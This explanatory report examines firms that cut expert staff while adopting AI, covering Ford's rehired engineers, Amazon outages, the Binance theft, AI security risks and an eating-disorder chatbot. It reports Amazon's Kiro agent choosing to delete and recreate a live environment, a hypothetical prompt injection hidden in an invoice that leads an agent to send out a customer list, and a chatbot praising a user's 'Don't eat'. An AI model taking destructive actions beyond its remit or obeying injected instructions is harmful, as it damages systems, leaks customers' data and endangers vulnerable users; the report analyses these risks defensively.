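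If the same were true of a claims office, its ability to settle claims by hand would depend on how many it still settles that way, and hardly at all on its thirty years in the business. But the 4% figure comes from aircraft assembly in the 1970s and is not a valid estimate for insurance. Lockheed also saw its loss of skill immediately in its labour bill, whereas a claims office would not see it in its count of closed claims.

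AI might also slow this kind of forgetting. The customer-support assistant was trained on the company's own conversations, including those of its best agents, and it passed on to newcomers some of those agents' tacit knowledge, which the company could keep after the agents left. But that knowledge would go out of date. When the company changes its product, somebody has to work out how to solve the new problems before there are good conversations to train the assistant on.

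### What to measure over the long term

Most of these disputes persist because researchers have tested people for minutes or months, while the fears are about what happens over years. To find out whether experts lose skill, a firm or hospital could randomly assign them either to work with AI all the time or to do a regular share of their cases without it. It would test everyone unaided on comparable new cases at the start and after six months, two years and five years. A further test, after a month without AI for everyone, would separate habit from loss of skill, since a drop caused by habit should reverse quickly. The study would have to be large, because detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25% with 80% power would take about 3,400 examinations in each period. That is more than four times as many as the Polish centres had, and allowing for differences between doctors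 would raise the number further.

The useful measure of juniors' expertise is how many of each year's recruits can judge a difficult case unaided after five years, comparing those who learned with AI drafts with those who first had to reach their own answer. Headcounts are a poor guide, and quiz scores on the day of training are not much better. The first recruits to start their careers with ChatGPT are only now approaching the five-year mark.

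An organisation needs to test its staff's collective knowledge separately, because individual test scores don't measure it. Once a year, the insurer could process a day's claims without the software and record how long that took, what went wrong and which steps nobody present knew how to do. If the results worsened while the same handlers still did well on their individual tests, they would be losing knowledge they had only held as a group.

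## What happened at firms that cut staff and relied on AI

Firms rarely publish tests like these, so outsiders have to judge AI-related cuts from executives' remarks, leaked documents and surveys. Ford and Amazon are the best-known cautionary examples. Both companies cut thousands of office staff and later had problems involving AI, but the link between the cuts and the problems is weaker than most headlines suggest, particularly at Amazon.

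### What Ford admitted

In June 2026 the market research firm JD Power ranked Ford first among mainstream car brands for initial quality, and Ford executives told reporters how the company had achieved this. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Ford had therefore hired 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards", over three years, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Many had worked for Ford before, and others came from suppliers.

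Ford had been adding these 350 people since about 2023, and some of them had never left, although some headlines, such as Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, described a sudden reversal. In a later statement, quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford says it added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Ford's announcement of the ranking (2026) gives a figure of roughly 300 and describes all of them as hired. Promotions may account for the other 50, but Ford has not published a breakdown or said how many of the 350 were returning, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lost expertise it recovered.

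The exaggerated version also appears in a public database of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls*, Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI systems, and 94 recalls resulted. Software labelled seven of eleven news articles about Ford's announcement as reports of an AI incident and the other four as background. Two of the eleven, apparently versions of the same Bloomberg story, received different labels.

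### Why the engineers had left

Poon said many experienced employees left before Ford could pass their knowledge on to its AI systems, according to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026). The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes him as vague about why they left and reports that Ford has shed roughly 5,300 salaried jobs since its employment peak in 2020.

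Ford gave other reasons for its cuts at the time. In 2019 it dismissed salaried staff to remove layers of management, as part of an $11 billion restructuring (Fortune, 2019). The following year, while expecting a loss because of the pandemic, it sought to cut another 1,400 salaried jobs through voluntary retirement buyouts (The Truth About Cars, *Ford to Cut 1,400 Salaried Positions in U.S. Through Buyout Initiative*, 2020). In 2023 its chief executive, Jim Farley, said, "I can't afford to be 25% less efficient" (Fortune, 2023).

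There is no good evidence that AI caused the original departures from Ford. Whatever the motive, a retirement buyout is a quick way to lose tacit knowledge, because it appeals mostly to long-serving employees. AI may have made the loss seem tolerable. A company that believes its software can work from written requirements has less reason to replace a retiring engineer, or to ask what she knows before she leaves. Poon's remarks fit that explanation, though he did not offer it. The Ford case is therefore better evidence about relying on AI after experts leave than about dismissing experts to replace them with AI.

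### What the veterans did to the AI tools

Ford has freed the veterans from daily production schedules to run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they look for ways a part could fail before the drawings reach a factory. They also mentor younger engineers. Ford kept its AI tools, and Carscoops reports that the veterans retrained them and improved how the tools collect data. Ford has not explained the retraining in technical detail, so the veterans may have corrected the examples the software learns from, added rules to it, or both.

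The earlier tools had amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws, according to The Next Web. This is plausible for software that works from written requirements. A requirement might specify the pressure a hose connection must withstand but omit that assembly workers often fail to push that type of connector all the way in. An engineer who had dealt with the resulting leaks would know to ask about this.

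Ford still uses AI heavily where a fault is easy to confirm. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, describes a vision system, built from ordinary smartphones, that checks hose and electrical connections in 33 plants. When it finds a problem, it alerts an operator, who can inspect and fix the connection on the spot. Ford also runs more than 100,000 AI-powered tests on its vehicle software and can repeat them after a late change. It set up a 40-person team to oversee software quality.

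### What the quality ranking can show

JD Power measures how many problems owners experience per 100 vehicles in their first 90 days. JD Power (2026) combined 78,514 owners' answers with repair data. Ford did much worse in JD Power's separate study of longer-term dependability, according to SlashGear's *JD Power Has Named Its Most Dependable Large Light-Duty Pickup For 2026*.

| Problems per 100 vehicles | Ford | Industry average |
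|---|---|---|
| Initial quality, 2025 | 193 | 192 |
| Initial quality, 2026 | 152 | 175 |
| Longer-term dependability, 2026 | 228 | 204 |

Ford's initial quality improved by 41 points, but the whole industry improved by 17, so only the other 24 points need an explanation specific to Ford. The measure also covers more than engineering failures, and better cupholders were the biggest contributor to the industry's improvement this year.

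Ford's largest gain was in infotainment (screens and phone connections), where it scored 12.2 points better than the industry average. That is more than half of its overall 23-point lead. Ford credits its software gains to automated testing and presents the veterans' design reviews as a separate effort, so the infotainment gain may owe more to automation than to the veterans.

The company made many other changes in the same period. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader. It also replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations and began involving suppliers earlier in design. Because so many changes happened at once in a single company, nobody can isolate the effect of the 350 people.

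A 90-day survey also can't show whether the cars will last. The poor dependability score may reflect how Ford worked before the veterans arrived, because that study covers older vehicles. Recalls have a similar delay. By late June 2026, Ford had issued 51 recalls that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than double the number from the next manufacturer. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator" and would not say when they would fall. They are also an imperfect measure of quality, since regulators influence them. In 2025, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, suggested that federal pressure on Ford helped explain its record number of recalls (LaReau, 2025, *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem*).

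Warranty costs may be a better guide. Ford says they fell in 2025, and Farley has put the benefit from lower warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars", Quartz reports. In October, Whiston (2026) judged in *Ford Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, that Ford was managing warranty costs well. The improvement therefore looks real, but its cause is uncertain.

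### The outages in Amazon's shop

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that Amazon staff had prepared for a meeting about the problems. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but that reference was deleted before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts this alongside a note, obtained by CNBC, in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website.

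Amazon published a rebuttal saying that none of the recent incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed systems that had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon denied that AI had written faulty code in one week's incidents, while the deleted line was about AI-assisted changes over several months. An engineer who asks an AI tool how to configure a system and then types the command herself has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Amazon has not published how many of the earlier incidents involved AI. But someone may have deleted the line because it was wrong, and checking that would require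 the incident records.

The claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. The system should have contained the mistake, but bad advice from an AI tool helped cause it. An engineer can follow an outdated wiki page without AI, but if she opens the page herself, she may notice that nobody has edited it for years. An AI answer based on the same page may not show how old the page is. Someone who had worked on the system for a long time might have spotted the problem anyway, but no public evidence shows whether Amazon had such a person on the team or had lost one.

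The Financial Times also reported that, as a remedy, Amazon would require a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives both versions. One guess that fits both is that Amazon considered the rule and dropped it. Such a rule would work only if the company had enough senior engineers with time to understand what they were approving.

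### Kiro and the layoffs

A similar argument had followed a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change a system. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it called user error, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

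Both "user error" and "AI error" can be fair descriptions, because somebody gave the agent more access than it needed and the agent then took a destructive approach to the problem. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee was also counting a second incident involving AI, which Amazon said had not affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. That winter, after the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This human check was different from the rule reported in March.

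Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. No source shows that these layoffs caused any of the outages. Nobody has identified a team that lost the person who would have caught the mistake, and if the deleted line meant the third quarter of 2025, the pattern had begun before the October cuts. The role of AI in the layoffs is also unclear. Chief executive Andy Jassy predicted in June 2025 that AI would let Amazon employ fewer people, but in October he attributed the cuts to culture, while a separate company memo cited "transformative technology". Amazon's experience is reasonable evidence that AI advice can contribute to an outage even at a company with many skilled engineers, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the engineers leave.

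### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Articles about Ford and Amazon often appear beside figures suggesting that firms regret AI-related cuts. The most widely repeated figure comes from Gartner, which predicted in September 2026 that by 2029 employers would have to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off because of AI, often at much higher cost (Tilo, 2026, *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*). Gartner repeated the prediction in late October, and Woollacott (2026, *Replacing workers with AI?*) covered it in November under a subheading that called it new research, so a reader could easily have taken the two reports for separate findings.

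Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, collects Gartner's October version and two surveys from other companies that sell services to employers.

| Source | Figure | Who it describes | Kind of evidence | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 30% rehired by 2029 | Employees replaced by AI | Forecast, with no sample or method given | Advice on workforce planning |
| SHL | 51% would want a substantial pay rise before returning | Workers replaced by AI, within a poll of more than 2,000 US and UK adults | Survey of intentions | Tests of employees' abilities |
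| Careerminds | 32.7% had rehired for a quarter to half of the roles they cut, and 35.6% for more than half | Organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, number not given | Survey of past behaviour | Support for dismissed workers |

Gartner's October announcement made the forecast conditional on employers failing to overhaul their workforce planning, and introduced a framework for the overhaul. The forecast will be hard to prove wrong, because Gartner can credit better planning if employers rehire fewer workers than it predicted. Even if the forecast is correct, it implies that 70% of the replaced workers will not be rehired.

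SHL's 51% is probably based on far fewer than 2,000 people, because only some of the adults polled can have lost a job to AI. If 100 of them had, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. People also tend to ask for more in a survey than they accept in a negotiation, especially if they have been out of work for months.

The Careerminds survey is the only one of the three that covers what firms have already done. Its figures imply that 31.7% of firms had refilled less than a quarter of the roles, assuming everyone answered. The average firm had therefore refilled between 26% and 60%. That could mean employers have already passed the level Gartner expects by 2029, but the two figures measure different things. Careerminds counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and a firm can refill a role without bringing back the person who held it. The survey also has no comparison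 group. Companies often hire again after ordinary layoffs when business picks up, so refilling roles doesn't prove that AI failed to do the work.

### Cuts that appear to have held

The Swedish payments company Klarna only partly reversed its staff reduction. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of customer service, and the company began recruiting human agents again. But in November of that year it reported that its workforce had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because it had not replaced people who left.

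Salesforce may be another example. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the software company needed fewer people after it cut 4,000 support jobs, Roytburg reports. But Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support, so Benioff has an interest in describing the cut as a success. Block made its cuts in February 2026, too recently for the slower effects on expertise to appear.

Two of these examples probably involve customer support because mistakes there surface quickly. A customer who gets a wrong answer often complains within minutes, so a company can find out fairly soon that it has cut too far, as Klarna seems to have done. In work where errors stay hidden for years, a firm could keep its smaller workforce for that long simply because nobody left can see the errors. The surveys may miss some of the firms that have lost the most, because a firm has to notice a problem before it rehires.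 News coverage has the opposite bias, because a company that cuts staff and carries on normally is less newsworthy.

### What it costs to buy expertise back

Higher pay may be one of the smaller costs of rehiring experts, though it is usually the first that people mention. Suppose an insurer dismisses six claims handlers who cost $100,000 a year each. After a year it finds that it needs three of them back and has to offer 30% more. It now pays the three $390,000 a year, $90,000 more than if it had kept them. But it saved $300,000 by doing without them for a year, enough to cover the higher pay for more than three years. It also still saves the salaries of the other three. If severance, recruitment and the year's uncaught errors cost little, the insurer saves money overall.

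Ford's errors cost far more than the 350 veteran engineers it brought in. Recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg. Assuming each engineer cost $200,000 a year, together they would cost $70 million, or about 1.5% of that. The hiring would pay for itself even if it prevented only a small share of the recalls. Ford also needed relatively few people. The 350 equal about 7% of the salaried jobs it had shed since 2020, and some were promotions rather than new hires.

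Money does less to shorten the delay. Ford took about three years to assemble the group, even though it could draw on a large pool of people from suppliers and retired employees who understood how cars fail. Hospitals can also recruit experienced staff from other hospitals, and insurers from other insurers. But general skill is easier to hire than knowledge of one firm's own systems. A handler from a rival insurer could recognise a suspicious invoice on her first day, but she would not know how to undo a duplicated batch of payments. A returning handler would know, unless the insurer had changed the system while she was away. If nobody who understands the system is willing to come back, the insurer has to work it out again, perhaps during the next failure.

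So a firm can probably recover much of its lost expertise by hiring, if the skill is common in its industry and former staff are still available. How fully firms recover is unknown, because the companies hold the data that would show it. Ford could publish how many of the 350 engineers were former employees and how long they had been away. It added the engineers over three years, so some parts must have gone through design without them. Ford could also compare warranty claims for those parts with claims for similar parts that the veterans reviewed.

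Amazon already writes a review after each significant incident. It could count the incidents that involved AI advice or AI-made changes, and divide by the total number of such changes. The total is essential because if AI assisted 60% of all changes but only 40% of those that caused incidents, the AI-assisted changes would be safer than the others. To test the effect of the layoffs, Amazon could compare incident rates before and after January 2026 in teams that lost experienced engineers and teams that kept them.

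## Consequences for data security

Data theft may go unnoticed because the original files stay in place when someone copies them. A firm that has lost the people who understood its systems could therefore expose customer data for months without knowing.

An organisation that has lost in-house expertise can expose its data by giving an AI agent too much access, approving insecure AI-generated code, closing a genuine security alert because AI classified it as harmless, or letting staff paste confidential material into tools whose terms they don't understand. Experienced employees might prevent any of these mistakes, though they also make them. The evidence that AI brings these risks is much stronger than the evidence that staff cuts make them worse.

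### Permissions nobody questions

Suppose the insurer sets up an AI agent to summarise repair invoices. To connect it quickly, staff reuse the account of a claims supervisor who has left, which can open every customer file and send email outside the company. A contractor's invoice then arrives with a hidden request for the customer list. The agent treats the request as an instruction and sends the list. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection. It triggers no alarm, because the agent used a valid account and did only what that account permits.

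The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, warns of attacks that deceive AI agents and argues that telling an agent to ignore outside instructions is not enough. The firm should also limit what the agent can reach, so that it does little damage even if someone deceives it. For instance, permission to read a record should be separate from permission to change it, and permission to draft an email from permission to send one.

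Following this advice requires someone who knows what the agent needs. The supervisor would have known that summarising an invoice requires access to one claim file and no ability to send email. The IT department can see which permissions the account has but not why it has them. Because withdrawing the wrong one might stop payments, the department may leave them all in place. Amazon's Kiro also had more access than it needed, although this led to an interruption rather than a leak.

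### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's AI tools to get further into its systems. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that American investigators blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report, which traces the attack to June. An engineer on the team that looks after the wallets that hold Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a tampered developer tool. The company noticed the malware, gave him a new machine and changed his login details, but by then the attackers knew what his job was and whom he worked with.

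In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They interviewed him for a position at a company that didn't exist and persuaded him to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November investigators and crypto companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, but copied medical records can't be frozen in this way.

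Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other ingredients, among them a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission", and points out that none of them required AI. Companies have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, but Segal argues that few have asked what attackers could do with the AI tools the companies themselves use. (Cybore's product looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so the firm gains from worry about fake interviews.)

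For this reason, each permission needs an informed owner, someone who knows why a tool has it and what an intruder could do with it. An intruder working from an engineer's computer looks like that engineer, so checking who has logged in isn't enough. An informed owner could have asked beforehand why an AI tool available on one engineer's computer could help somebody take over two others. Someone at Binance may have asked this and accepted the risk.

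The theft is weaker evidence about AI-written code than one headline suggests: *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). Vibe coding means letting AI write software from plain-language requests. According to the article, the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program that software engineers use. He could have made the same mistake while looking for almost any other tool.

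The record theft is not evidence about staff cuts either, since no report has linked it to any. It happened at Binance, whose co-chief executive Yi He said in April that the company was giving priority to hiring and might not need the large-scale layoffs seen elsewhere in the industry (Gill, 2026, *Binance CEO Says No ‘Large‑Scale Layoffs’ Planned*). The rival exchange Coinbase did announce a staff cut of about 14% in May, citing volatile markets and AI. Bloomberg's *Coinbase to Cut 14% of Staff, Citing Volatile Markets and AI* (2026) reports that some Coinbase teams may now consist of one person, who would act as engineer, designer and product manager. That person would have no colleague on the team to question a permission.

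Layoffs could still make this type of attack easier, because people who fear for their jobs go to more interviews. Segal also points out that an employee who suspects an interview was a trap has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it would reveal the job search. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such an interview.

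### Code that runs but isn't safe

The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reports that AI-written code now compiles almost every time. Even a manager who knows nothing about programming can see whether a program runs, but its security is much harder to judge.

Suppose the insurer asks AI to build a web page where customers describe their damage and handlers read the descriptions. The page works in every test, so the manager approves it, but it does not make customers' text harmless before displaying it. Somebody submits a description containing hidden code, a handler's browser runs the code, and the sender gains access to the files the handler can open. An experienced web developer would have checked for this flaw, known as cross-site scripting, because it has affected websites for decades.

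Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, has tested how often AI makes such mistakes. According to its *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), AI introduced a risky flaw in 44% of all tasks and failed to protect code against cross-site scripting 85% of the time. In the latest round, described in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode gave 80 tasks to 11 new models. The best, GPT-5.5, produced secure code 68% of the time, while six of the others did so 50% to 53% of the time. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) adds that models built for coding were no more secure than general-purpose ones.

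The average pass rate across more than 100 models is 56%, up from 55% in Veracode's first report. Including older models slows any rise in the average, but more than half of the newest models scored below that average. The results date from July, so they leave out Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models, which may do better.

The 44% is a failure rate on security tasks, not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. It also isn't evidence that people write safer code, which would require comparing people and AI on the same tasks. A firm can reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully, since GPT-5.5 would produce 32 flawed results per 100 tasks and the weakest models about 50.

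The number of flaws also depends on how much code AI writes. Veracode reports that AI writes roughly half of the code at firms that have adopted AI coding tools. Suppose the insurer's developers use GPT-5.5 for 50 changes that affect security. At Veracode's rate, 16 would contain a flaw. Experts who caught 70% of the flaws would miss about five, while staff who caught 20% would miss about 13.

Scanning software could narrow that gap, because it recognises common flaws such as cross-site scripting without an expert's help. It is less useful when staff know a rule but have not written it down. If AI writes a page that lets every claims handler open every medical report, the code may contain nothing a scanner would flag. Catching the error takes someone who knows that handlers who settle burst-pipe claims should not see medical reports.

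### Alerts closed on an AI's word

Arctic Wolf, which monitors other companies' security, claims that AI agents now resolve 60% of its customers' investigations without human involvement. People and AI share another 38%, up from 1% a year earlier, and people handle only 2% alone, according to Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026). The 60% presumably includes any real attacks that an agent wrongly dismissed.

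At the insurer, an alert might report that an account copied thousands of customer files at two in the morning. The AI finds that the nightly backup normally does the same at that hour, and closes the alert. An analyst who was there in the spring would remember that the backup now runs from a different account. The AI's explanation is reasonable given the information it has, and a new analyst who reads it will probably agree.

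High accuracy is little reassurance when genuine attacks are rare. If 10,000 alerts include ten genuine attacks, software that dismissed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time. The firm needs to know what share of the genuine attacks the AI dismisses, which is hard to measure because there are so few. If the AI closes 6,000 alerts and three of them are genuine attacks, an expert who rechecks 300 at random has only about a one in seven chance of finding any of the three.

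A correct response to an alert can still be incomplete. In June, Binance found the infected computer and replaced it, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the wallet team. An investigator has to know how the firm is organised and who works with whom to guess whom the attackers would approach next. More experienced investigators might not have foreseen the fake interview either. It is plausible that AI will dismiss a real attack and that none of the remaining staff will notice, but this is not yet a documented pattern.

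### Confidential data in outside tools

Suppose a claims handler needs to summarise a 40-page medical report quickly and pastes it into a free chatbot. The insurer pays for an AI service whose contract forbids the supplier to keep text the insurer's staff enter, but the employee who negotiated that contract has left, and nobody has told the handler that the free chatbot's terms are different. The chatbot's provider now holds the report and can use it in any way those terms allow. The summary is correct and the claim closes on time, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong.

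IBM's 2025 study found that data breaches cost more at organisations with weak rules on AI or heavy use of unapproved AI tools, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). IBM sells security services. The finding also does not prove that the tools raised the costs, because a firm that does not control its staff's use of AI may be careless about passwords and backups too.

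This mistake probably depends less than the others on how many experts a firm employs. A handler with fifteen years' experience may know no more about a chatbot's terms than a new recruit, and one well-informed person can write a clear rule for the whole firm. But somebody has to update the rule when suppliers change their terms. The firm cannot simply leave this to the supplier, because data protection law may require the firm to supervise outside companies that handle its data, as 이 points out for South Korea.

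### Whether firms are cutting security staff

In Barracuda's October 2026 survey of 2,000 IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries, 56% reported workforce reductions linked to AI. The reductions were evenly divided between entry-level and higher-level roles, according to *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026). Barracuda sells security products, so it benefits if customers feel short of staff.

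Barracuda's figure is far higher than the New York Fed's, which found that 4% of service firms using AI had laid workers off because of it. But Barracuda asked whether AI had affected security headcount "at all", so a firm that left one post unfilled could count the same as one that dismissed half its team. Most of the firms also kept people in an important role, as 69% combined AI or automation with human investigation and decisions when responding to incidents.

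Some firms seem to have cut both entry-level and senior jobs. According to Information Age, 64% of the 200 Australian respondents reported AI-linked reductions, with 45% of the respondents reporting them in entry-level jobs and 33% in senior ones. Those two figures add up to 78%, which is 14 points more than 64%, so about 14% must have reported both. Such a firm loses some of the experts who can judge the AI's work and some of the juniors who might have replaced them.

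Other sources offer less support for the idea that AI is shrinking security teams. The AI Workforce Consortium, founded in 2024 to promote training, found that senior cybersecurity roles in the G7 countries grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%, SC Media reports. These figures appear to come from job advertisements, which measure demand, not employment. A firm that dismissed three analysts and then advertised for one would be counted in both the consortium's figures and Barracuda's. *Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll* (Kelly, 2026) describes security teams as growing, but too slowly to keep up with attacks.

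ISC2, a professional body that certifies security specialists, attributes layoffs and hiring freezes to economic pressure. Kessel's *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform* reports that ISC2's workforce study found 28% of organisations had adopted AI security tools and another 41% were testing or evaluating them. More than 70% of respondents expected AI to create demand for more strategic and specialised roles.

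Kessel, a security specialist writing in a personal capacity, is more worried about which people leave than how many. Kessel argues that AI can find patterns, but experienced staff are needed to tell a breach from a badly configured system, so a firm that loses mostly senior people loses those who can check its AI's work. Kessel doesn't cite a breach that happened this way. But if demand for senior staff is growing as fast as the consortium's figures suggest, a firm that dismisses its experts may struggle to replace them.

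### What AI does for defenders

The best argument for using AI in security is speed. Binance's attackers took the XRP in only four minutes, and whoever laundered the stolen money then moved it to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to the analysis firm Elliptic, quoted by Greig. No team of people can read an alert, discuss it and approve a response that quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, warns that defenders used to have months to fix a weakness but now have days and sometimes hours. A firm that kept all its analysts and refused to automate could well be less safe than one with a smaller team and good software.

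Most figures for the benefits come from companies with a commercial interest. Binance says its defences intercepted 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026 and protected $1.98 billion of users' money. It also reports that simulated attacks helped cut its phishing rate from 3.2% to 0.4%. Even if these numbers are right, a count of blocked attempts doesn't show how many others succeeded. The figures also mostly concern fraud against customers, whereas the October thieves targeted engineers.

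In an earlier attack, criminals tried to bribe staff at several exchanges. Binance and Kraken blocked the attempts with a combination of AI and strict access rules, while Coinbase lost data, according to DL News' *Binance and Kraken dodged Coinbase-style breaches using AI, employee access rules*. It is impossible to tell how much AI contributed. Access rules work only if somebody has worked out who needs access to what, and a firm needs the same knowledge to set an AI agent's permissions.

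AI's speed is most valuable once an attack has begun. Deciding beforehand which transfers need a second approval, or which accounts software can lock automatically, is slow work best done by people who know the business. An insurer could therefore automate most of its monitoring and still need a few experienced people to set limits on what the software can do.

### What breach investigations would need to record

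Australian organisations reported 667 data breaches to the national privacy regulator in the first half of 2026, almost the same as the 662 in the previous six months. Breaches that affected at least a million people rose from four to 11. With only 15 such breaches across the two periods, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Information Age reported these figures under a heading about breaches getting bigger as security teams get smaller, but the totals don't show which organisations had cut staff.

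To learn whether staffing contributes to breaches, investigators would have to record how many people were responsible for the affected system when the breach began and two years earlier, how experienced they were, who had left, and why. They would also have to find out who set the permission, approved the code or closed the alert, and whether that person knew enough to see the problem.

Part of this should be in the firm's technical logs. One recommendation is to record what an AI agent read, what it did and who approved its important actions. But attackers can erase such evidence. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the thieves had used a self-destruct mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Firms therefore need a copy of the logs that an intruder cannot reach. The reasons people left will be in personnel files if anyone recorded them.

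Researchers would then need the same facts about similar firms that had reported no breach. In Barracuda's survey, 56% of all firms said they had cut security staff because of AI, so finding such cuts at half of breached firms would not by itself show that the cuts made breaches more likely. The comparison could still mislead, because a firm with too few experts may never discover that someone has copied its data. It would then be counted among the firms with no breach, making deep cuts look safer than they are.

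## Consequences for health-related tasks

A medical error eventually reaches a patient, who may recognise it. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, found out in this way that its chatbot was giving dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Two months earlier it had told its helpline staff that they would lose their jobs, but the dismissals did not cause the chatbot's fault, which predated them.

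### The helpline and the chatbot

NEDA had run its helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. The helpline had five or six paid employees, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any time, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Helpline worker Abbie Harper explains in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that the paid staff trained the volunteers, monitored every emergency and took over conversations when necessary. Some of the paid staff had recovered from eating disorders themselves.

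Contacts to the helpline had more than doubled since the start of the pandemic, and many came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. In the summer of 2022 the staff asked for adequate staffing and continuing training. Dissatisfied with the response, they decided to form a union. Four of the five eligible employees voted for it and one cast a void ballot, according to *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023) from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections. The NLRB certified the result on 27 March 2023.

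Four days later NEDA told the staff that it would lay them off in June. Its board chair, Geoff Craddock, spoke of "a transition to Tessa", its chatbot, around 1 June. NEDA denied that the union was the reason and cited the long waits, the volunteers' lack of crisis training, and new reporting duties that had increased its legal risk and insurance premiums. Harper called the decision union busting. The union filed a charge over the dismissals but withdrew it on 31 May, according to NLRB's *NEDA* (2023), which gives no reason. Because of the withdrawal, the NLRB never ruled on the charge.

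Psychologists led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis had designed Tessa, with NEDA's funding, for the narrower purpose of taking users through a several-week course on body image. In a small study, worries about weight and shape fell more among college students who used it than in a comparison group. Its replies came from a script, which Fitzsimmons-Craft said meant that it couldn't "go off the rails".

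Fixed replies can still do harm if the software shows one at the wrong moment. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) had already described how hard such a program is to build. WHYY reports an exchange from the team's research in which the chatbot asked for a small healthy eating goal, the user answered "Don't eat", and the chatbot's next reply congratulated the user on their hard work.

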